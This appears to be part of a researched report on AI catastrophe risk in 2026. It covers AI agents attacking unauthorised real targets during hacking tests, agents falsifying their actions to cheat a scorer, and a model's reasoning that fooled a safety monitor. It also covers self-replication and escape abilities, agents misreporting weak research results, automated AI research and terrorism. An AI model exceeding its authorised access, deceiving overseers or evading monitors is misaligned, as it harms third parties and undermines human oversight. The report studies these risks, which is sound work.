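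The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) lists Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the other developers that disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by agents in 2026.

### Whether a model could survive on its own

None of these incidents reached full persistence, in which a model runs beyond anyone's control. To do that outside its developer's systems, a model would have to obtain a copy of its own files, find computers powerful enough to run it, pay for them, and keep the copy running without anyone noticing. AISI tests such skills with self-replication exercises and has published a benchmark for them called RepliBench. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

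The tests use simplified, controlled settings, so the rise doesn't mean that a model has a 60% chance of escaping. If a real escape required four independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Security staff would also be trying to stop it. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI had seen signs of such abilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model it tested had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously.

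The Mythos 5 incident provides a little evidence from outside the laboratory. The model needed a phone number to open an email account, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, including looking for cryptocurrency. All of them failed, and it then found a free email service that did not require a number. This suggests that the model was not ready to raise enough money to rent a data centre, but one failure while it was pursuing something else is weak evidence about what it could do if it tried harder.

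A rogue system could hide on its developer's own machines instead of escaping, since the files, chips and electricity are already there. The OpenAI agents made some progress towards this. They gained administrator access to an internal software store in June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face locked them out, and intrusions into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

The evidence that AI systems are disposed to go rogue is weaker. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself to an outside system or deliberately tried to escape, and AISI saw no agent try to break out of its test environment. OpenAI's agents did break out of theirs, but their recorded reasons were about the test, not their own survival.

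### Bad tests or bad models

Some people think the incidents mostly show that the tests were run badly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier uses the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way that nobody wanted.

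Strong arguments support this view. Each of the main cases happened during a hacking exercise, so someone had already told the model to attack something. The usual filters were off, the model had a way to reach the internet, and the task was often very hard or impossible. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Few customers will ever run a model under these conditions.

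But a bad set-up does much better at explaining why a model was able to attack than why it tried to. Different models in the same position behave differently, so the set-up can't be the whole cause. Anthropic restarted AISI's exercise from one point in the record of the attempted attack on the software project. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

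AISI also changed the summary it gave Mythos 5 to state plainly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When researchers asked whether the attack would cause harm, the model often said yes and then attacked anyway. This behavior is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Judging by their reasoning, the agents at Hugging Face also understood their limits.

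Better containment would still prevent many such incidents, whatever is wrong with the models, but it's less certain how long it will keep working. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that tighter security alone won't prevent more incidents as agents become more capable.

### From a test score to a takeover

Even if the models are partly at fault, cheating on a test is far from taking over the world. The sceptics' best evidence is that the attack on Hugging Face lost momentum. One agent, which had coordinated much of the cheating, assigned others to find out whether Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test. They found no connection, and the coordinating agent seemed to lose interest. Activity on the message board also fell as the break-in produced little that would help fool the scorer and many agents stopped running. A system that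 valued power for its own sake would presumably have tried to keep its access to such an important company.

People who worry about takeover can accept all of this, because their argument doesn't require an AI that values power for its own sake. Passwords, computers, allies and the ability to alter records are useful for almost any goal. At OpenAI, agents sought all four just for a test score, a goal that lasted only a few days. An agent with a year-long task would have a reason to keep whatever access it gained.

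The attack also tested Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of copies would coordinate. The OpenAI agents created rough versions of job descriptions and a hierarchy in about four days, without human help. The chief coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. The agents also agreed on ways to claim a job, object to a plan or ask others to wait.

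The agents' coordination was far from perfect. They impersonated one another by accident, ignored requests to wait, and overwrote each other's work. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead. The group also had advantages that an attempted takeover would lack. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same internal model, many were trying to solve the same problem, and for several days nobody opposed them.

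A takeover would also require systems to deceive their overseers for a long time. The agent in AISI's exercise deceived strangers with some skill, but it left a full record for AISI to read. The OpenAI agents did little to disguise their reasoning, even while falsifying their actions. Such reasoning gives overseers useful warning, as long as developers can still read it and it remains honest. But one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

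The incidents don't show whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question about their disposition. METR wanted independent investigations of such cases to ask that question, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues left it out. AISI's experiments show that Mythos 5 would knowingly attack a stranger's software project, but that is very far from knowingly killing people. Anthropic had tested for the latter a year earlier, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one deliberately artificial scenario, a majority of the models tested cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die. The executive was fictional and the models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about what current agents would do to real people.

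### Are newer models better behaved?

Developers have tried to train these faults out. Since the summer, three organisations have compared newer models with older ones in situations like those above.

| Tester | What it measured | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Severely harmful actions in a replica of a badly configured hacking test | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
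| OpenAI | Going beyond authorised targets in a hard or impossible task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| AISI | Completed supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |

A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. The last two rows compare the same two models, with opposite results. OpenAI ran its test without the safeguards that protect the public version. AISI reported its result on 28 September, and The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the rates. AISI used a pre-release version of Astra, switched off OpenAI's hacking filters, and simulated everything, so no real project was at risk.

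The two results can both be right. OpenAI based its test on lessons from the Hugging Face incident, and a developer that has just had such an incident will probably train its next model to avoid that kind of mistake. AISI's exercise involved a different kind of misconduct. AISI also counted only the attacks that the model completed, so the rate depends partly on skill. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it might complete more attacks even if it were no more willing to start them.

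A fall to zero in a developer's own test is therefore weak evidence that the underlying tendency is gone. In OpenAI's simulations of ordinary coding work, Astra took about half as many seriously objectionable actions as GPT-5.6 Sol, a much smaller improvement than a fall to zero.

Another problem with all these tests is that a model may detect that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real system. But Mythos 5 incorrectly stated that it was in a simulation.

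### Official judgements

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

That judgement came before the models responsible for most of the incidents above, and before any of the incidents were public, though Anthropic's earliest had already happened unnoticed. The incidents don't contradict it, because loss of control in this sense corresponds to persistence or takeover, and no incident reached either. But they make it out of date as a description of what AI systems will do without permission. AISI had seen no spontaneous harmful behaviour eight months before August, when it described what its agents had done as "possible,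 sustained, and new". It said it did not yet know how likely such behaviour was outside tests.

Anthropic has since subjectively graded the three models it studied in depth on a scale from red to green. Mythos 5 got red for ignoring strong evidence that its surroundings were real, while Opus 4.7 got nothing worse than yellow. Anthropic considers the misconduct serious but unlikely to arise in ordinary use, and does not regard it as a new kind of misalignment. It admits that its checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe.

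OpenAI judges Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. The model's system card adds that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in every setting (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies are rating how often their models break rules, which is little evidence of how likely a takeover is.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated at OpenAI, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack is "a major warning shot" and might be the last one we get. This is her personal opinion, and the joint report does not include that prediction.

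### Did rogue AI arrive before misuse?

Neither rogue AI nor misuse of AI has yet caused a catastrophe. Among the smaller incidents described here, misuse came first. Anthropic disclosed the Chinese spying campaign in November 2025, and the attack on Mexican government agencies began that December, while the earliest rogue incident took place in January 2026. Rogue AI came first only if its small unauthorised acts are compared with catastrophic misuse.

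A difference of a month or two between small incidents means very little, because the dates depend on who was looking. Anthropic found its January incident in August, while gathering records for METR. Developers can search millions of records of their own tests, but they can't see what criminals do with an open-weight model on a private machine, so small rogue acts in company tests may be discovered more often than small acts of misuse.

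The incidents do change what a government would have to watch. OpenAI now treats a model's own unauthorised action and a person's misuse of it as two separate routes to severe harm from hacking. A regulator that inspected only released products would have missed the rogue incidents above, which took place during safety tests inside companies and a government institute. Several involved models that the public could not use.

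## AI that automates AI research and shortens the gaps

Most agents inside AI companies aren't taking hacking tests. They write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. In August 2026 about 30,000 of them were doing such work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

Karnofsky includes AI research among his six dangerous abilities because of its likely effect on the others, though inventing a better training method does no direct harm. Like Bengio, he thinks AI could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers, whereas the top teams of 2024 probably had no more than a few hundred people each. If progress then sped up dramatically, AI could soon become far better at hacking, biology and persuasion. Training methods would also change quickly, perhaps in ways that made models more likely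 to develop dangerous goals.

Rivalry between countries adds to the danger. If a lead of a few months gave one country far better models, others would have strong reasons to hurry, steal its model files, or even fight over the few factories that make advanced chips.

Karnofsky gives several reasons to expect AI to automate AI research before most other research. Developers want this ability for themselves, so they are especially likely to train for it. AI experiments also give results relatively quickly, and the work requires little physical presence. Someone testing a new training method mostly needs chips, while a drug researcher has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

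### When the loop would sustain itself

AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and the new model helps more with the next round of research. People often call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out that some use the term for any such feedback and others only for fully autonomous or explosive growth.

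In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. If ideas become harder to find, each round of research could bring a smaller gain than the last, even with no humans involved. They ask instead whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model it would if:

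r × e × c > 1

- **r** is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set r at 1.
- **e** is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score.
- **c** measures how much better algorithms raise that score. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that a threefold improvement in algorithms adds about 7 points.

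So e would have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop does not yet seem strong enough to sustain itself.

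This result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and the staff gave it for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If the true gain were twofold, the return would be only about 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the required return would fall to about 7%, so a return of 9% would already sustain the loop. They also believe the return has been rising, which an average over 16 points would not show.

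### What could slow it down

Computing power is the most obvious limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers would have many more ideas to test but the same number of chips to test them on.

Companies can loosen this limit by using higher revenue to buy more chips, although that takes longer than improving software. The chips also need electricity and data centres to house them. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

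People can also limit the speedup. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents there spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing code took 60% of a project's time and AI made it instant, the project would finish 2.5 times as fast, and better coding models could not speed it up further.

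AI may also use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and discuss the view that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements also have a hard limit. For example, software that already uses its chip at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

A shortage of good training data could also slow progress. In the July note, two of the economics paper's authors say they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

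The loop of AI speeding up AI research could affect the order of catastrophes even if it eventually stopped. A burst of progress lasting only 18 months could make two dangerous abilities arrive much closer together.

### From a gap of years to a gap of months

A rough calculation shows how much the pace matters. Imagine that one catastrophe becomes possible when AI can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, about a working week, and a worse one when it can do tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year. If the time horizon doubles every D months, the gap between them is:

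D × log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) = D × log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 × D

Only the ratio of the two lengths matters. Tasks of 20 and 1,000 hours would give the same gap.

| Time for the horizon to double | Gap between the two abilities | Gap if progress were twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 38 months | 19 months |
| 4 months | 23 months | 11 months |
| 89 days | 16.5 months | 8 months |

The slowest rate is close to METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months. AISI's analysis of METR's data gives a doubling time of roughly four months, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024. The fastest rate may already reflect some help from AI, so halving its gap could count the same speed-up twice.

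If progress kept accelerating, the gap would shrink further. For example, if the first doubling took four months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the gap would be about 14 months instead of 23. If the pattern never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time. Real limits would stop the pattern long before then.

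No source sets the threshold for any catastrophe at 40 or 2,000 hours. Both lengths are also too long for anyone to measure well, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's usual time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which might be enough for a criminal who can try again but not for an AI system that needs a long deception to work the first time.

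The calculation also covers only when an ability will exist. Faster AI research would not make cells grow faster in a laboratory or give anyone a motive to attack. It might also improve some abilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect any sudden acceleration to come first in tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics. That would probably help hacking before it helped a novice in a laboratory, so automated research could widen some gaps while closing others.

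### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, based on internal records such as Slack messages. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads," meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area at AL5.

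All these figures are self-reported, and they measure Claude's share of the work, not the speed of progress. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

A newer outside estimate is close to that mark. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw unpublished test results and information about training. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, says METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research. The interval includes 2, so the estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding in September. If time horizons also grew 1.9 times as fast, a 23-month gap would shrink to about 12 months.

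METR's estimate has serious weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own set of benchmarks, which favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

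Other company figures look more dramatic but are weaker measures of progress. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, according to the company's filing for its stock market launch, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If METR is roughly right, the pace of improvement about doubled alongside that increase in code.

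Employees' estimates are also a poor guide. In informal polls in October, some of Anthropic's staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic for relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff in its February risk report, because such questions are hard to answer accurately. It also points out that research could speed up substantially long before AI does all of it.

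OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A chart from OpenAI's report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

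### A test on unpublished questions

Company figures can't show whether AI could do research without someone choosing the questions and noticing when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

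The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

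Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own way to answer the question. Better models have come out since. But the results fit the pattern in Anthropic's index, in which AI does much of the work and people still direct it.

There is some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which models and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, choosing a good next step is easier than running a whole project, and Anthropic was again testing its own model.

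AI can shorten the gaps before it can produce a good paper by itself. If METR's estimate is right, AI working mostly as an assistant has already nearly doubled one company's pace. It is harder to say how much further assistance can go before human judgement limits it. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute, which counts both computing power and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records gave it 8%.

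### Less time to learn from a smaller disaster

A smaller disaster may prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, as people often expect, but only if there is time to put them in place. If criminals need a year to cause a hacking disaster once AI makes it possible, and governments need another 18 months to investigate and bring in effective rules, the rules arrive after 30 months. If the more dangerous ability comes 38 months after the hacking ability, the rules are in place eight months before it. If the gap is 23 months, they are seven months late. If it is 11 months, the more dangerous ability exists before the hacking disaster has happened.

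Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, call this problem "adaptation lag". AI abilities change too quickly for safety measures and government oversight to keep up. They estimate that most necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare, longer than the 23-month gap.

Governments may also start late. According to Clymer and colleagues, as of April 2025 the American and British AI institutes examined models only before public release and had no way to track those that companies used internally. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has since announced plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could give warning before a disaster happens, if they can tell someone with the power to act.

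Automation may also make the warnings less reliable. If agents do most of the research, they will run many of the safety experiments, and Clymer and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could falsify the results or hide flaws in the code. People can check only a small part of this work. At Anthropic, an automatic system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases.

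Faster research could also help with safety, because the same agents can look for flaws in models and design better safeguards. How much it helps depends partly on what companies ask the agents to do. In one week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. The company cautions that safety research can require a lot of human work without much computing. Even a large increase in safety research would do little for protections outside AI companies, such as replacing old hospital computers or passing a law on DNA screening.

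Clymer and colleagues therefore want the main protections in place before AI can dramatically speed up its own improvement. By then, developers would be able to stop spies and their own AI agents from taking a model's files, and would quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerged inside the company. Governments would then have to act on test results instead of waiting for a disaster to confirm the danger.

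## What turns a capability into a disaster, and which disaster experts expect first

A government can learn from a test result what a model can do. To judge how soon a disaster might follow, it also needs to know how many people or AI systems will try something that could cause one, and how often they will succeed. The number of attempts depends mostly on who can use the model and who has a motive, while the success rate depends on skill, luck and the defences against them.

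### Attempts multiplied by success

In a simple model, there are n serious attempts a year at a certain kind of disaster, and each has a chance p of causing it. That kind of disaster then happens n × p times a year on average, which is its rate. When several kinds of disaster are possible, the chance that a particular kind comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. For example, if hacking causes 20 of every 32 disasters in the long run, it has a 20 in 32 chance of causing the first one.

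All the figures in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Attempts a year | Chance that each causes a disaster | Disasters a year | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 | about 62% |
| Biological | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | about 6% |
| Rogue AI | 1,000,000 agent runs | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | about 31% |

Together the three scenarios produce 0.32 disasters a year, or about one every three years. A biological attempt is ten times as likely to succeed as a cyber attempt, but a cyber disaster still comes first far more often because there are a hundred times as many cyber attempts. For rogue AI, an "attempt" is a run in which an agent does its work, and almost every run ends harmlessly.

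Small changes to the inputs can reverse the order:

| Change to the invented figures | Cyber first | Biological first | Rogue AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better defences halve the success of cyber attempts | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| Each agent run is ten times as likely to cause a disaster | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| Only far larger disasters count, which cuts cyber and rogue success a hundredfold and biological success by half | 15% | 77% | 8% |

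In the first row, the chance that a biological disaster comes first rises from 6% to 9%, even though the danger from pathogens has not increased. One risk's share of the total can rise because another risk has fallen.

A disaster that is unlikely to come first can still be the gravest risk. Suppose the average cyber or rogue AI disaster costs $20 billion, and one successful biological attack in ten starts a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If the other nine cost little, the average biological attack costs about $1 trillion. At the rates in the first table, the expected damage is $4 billion a year from cyber disasters, $2 billion from rogue AI and $20 billion from biological attacks. Biological attacks then account for 77% of the expected damage, despite having a 6% chance of coming first.

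Takeover doesn't fit into this sum, because nobody can sensibly put a number on the harm of permanently losing human control. If one rogue disaster in a thousand ended in takeover, the chance of takeover would be about one in 10,000 each year. Some people would consider this the most important number in the example, even though it has almost no effect on which disaster comes first.

### Independence, constant rates and missing scenarios

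The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones often aren't. A flaw in widely used software can help many attackers in the same week. Agents can also act together, as about 700 did in the attack on Hugging Face, so a million agent runs may amount to far fewer than a million independent attempts. If the average rates are right, this dependence doesn't change the expected number of disasters. It does make them cluster, so a country could have ten years without a disaster and then three in a month.

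It also assumes that the rates stay constant, but better models and wider access should push them up. A danger that grows later is less likely to come first, even if it eventually becomes the most common. Suppose the biological rate starts at 0.02 and doubles every year, while the others stay the same. It reaches 0.32 in the fifth year and overtakes cyber, but by the end of the fourth year there is already a 78% chance that some disaster has happened.

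The success rates are very hard to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent run has less than a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster, a tester would need about 30 million runs without one. Smaller incidents give a rough guide. Claude broke into real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first searched. At that rate, about one break-in in 425 would have to become a catastrophe for one run in ten million to end in catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the true fraction is higher or lower, and hacking tests are unlike ordinary use. According to the Harvard Gazette, rogue agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia during 2026. It is mildly reassuring that none of the breaches described earlier was a catastrophe.

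The total also omits dangers nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They recommend that analysts systematically invent and refine disaster scenarios alongside their numerical work. Adding a missing scenario can only reduce the chance that each of the others comes first.

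### Who can get the model

Access can change much faster than motive. If a hacking tool that 200 people can use becomes available to 2,000 equally capable and willing people, the rate of cyber disasters in the example rises from 0.2 to 2 a year, and the average wait for one falls from five years to six months.

Open-weight models are the most obvious way for this to happen. Casper expects them to stay about six months behind closed models. Other estimates put the gap at about four months in general, and at four to seven months on hacking tasks for two leading Chinese models. With a gap of that size, an open-weight model with hacking skills like Astra's would appear in the first half of 2027, which fits the NCSC's forecast. After a closed model appears, defenders therefore have perhaps half a year to find and fix the flaws it can exploit.

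A lag in test scores is only a rough measure of when attackers get a useful tool. An open model may score well but still lose track of the steps in a long attack, or need more computing power than a small gang can afford. It may also be good at hacking but weak at biology, or the reverse.

There is no agreed rule for when such a model is too dangerous to release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares practices in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, and finds large differences in safety between developers. It proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment. This system could delay the release of the most dangerous models, but only if the leading open-weight developers in every country took part.

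Closed models also give dangerous help. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for conventional attacks from all four chatbots. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five models failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. These results show that refusals are unreliable, but not how much the answers would help a determined attacker beyond what they could already find or work out.

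Governments can also restrict access. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic had already released the models by then, so the order would have come too late if they had been open-weight.

Wars may spread access to AI in ways that neither companies nor regulators control. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI abilities will begin to reach armed groups through both traditional and new channels. It argues that more conflict between smaller powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, especially biological terrorism. It expresses the least certainty about whether AI will help groups coordinate.

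### What attackers want

Most terrorists don't use advanced technology, even when they could. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian concluded that AI's effect on terrorism would probably be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade, according to a Brazilian account of the study, Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026).

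The preference makes sense from an attacker's point of view. A terrorist group has little money and is often hiding from the police. Experiments take time, and every test, purchase and new recruit gives intelligence services another chance to notice the group. A rifle works the first time, but a group could spend two years on a pathogen and end up with arrests and no weapon.

Past fears about terrorist weapons of mass destruction support this view. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior American officials expected terrorists to use such weapons. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* finds that terrorists only experimented with crude versions that killed few people. But it also argues that many terrorists are well educated, and that AI and synthetic biology will probably let them create pathogens that earlier militants could not.

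We can't tell from the record whether terrorists avoided biological weapons because they prefer simple methods or because the weapons were too difficult. Better advice would matter far more if difficulty was the reason. Aum Shinrikyo's repeated attempts show that at least one group had the motive and lacked the skill. But attempts can still be rare if few groups have the motive, which is why the invented table has only two biological attempts a year.

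Fighters who prefer cheap and familiar tools may also come to prefer AI, since a chatbot costs little and millions of people already use one. The former Boko Haram members quoted by Homeland Security Newswire used AI for ordinary fighting, including learning how to turn drones into weapons. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." The same article reports that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. Both groups were using AI to get better at what they already did, rather than to make exotic weapons.

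Broekaert and Clarke, who study terrorism, point out that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are highly decentralised, so anything that makes an attack easier to plan is especially useful to their scattered followers. They criticise both predictions of pandemonium and the belief that developers can make AI purely beneficial.

The first mass-casualty attack in which AI makes a real difference could therefore be a bombing. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional threats about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and should hire experts in terrorism. The risk of AI-assisted bombings is easy to overlook because few capability thresholds cover it. AI's contribution would also be hard to establish afterwards. If bombers asked a chatbot for advice and killed 60 people, investigators would have to work out whether the bomb would have killed as many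 without that advice.

Most hackers aren't attempting a catastrophe. Ransomware gangs want victims who can recover and pay, and a state that wants lasting destruction has to consider retaliation. The number of AI-assisted attacks is therefore a poor measure of the number of attempts to cause a catastrophe.

Counting the people willing to cause a disaster doesn't help with rogue AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) explains that an AI agent's aims come from its training and rewards, and may not be visible to an investigator. A human attacker's ideology, friends and messages can reveal a plot, but an AI agent has no such network of contacts. It could also gather resources in hours, where a human campaign would take weeks or months. Police methods that depend on watching suspicious people would miss it.

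### The survey of 272 experts

One of the most widely quoted recent estimates comes from the MIT study whose damage figures appear in the opening table. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

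The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to September 2030. For each kind in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new protections, then assuming that both would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new protections | 95% interval for the average | With practical protections |
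|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | not in the main text | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |

The survey's figures for the top two risks are too close to rank them, and the two categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, whether with malware, a pathogen or an autonomous weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI's abilities, including hacking, weapons design and deception, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident. A biological attack could count under both. The researchers didn't ask whether a cyberattack or a biological attack will come first, and readers can't work it out from these categories.

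The intervals show how precisely the survey estimates the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues say that they disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. A few very high answers can also raise an average substantially. If four people say 5% and one says 85%, the average is 21%. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

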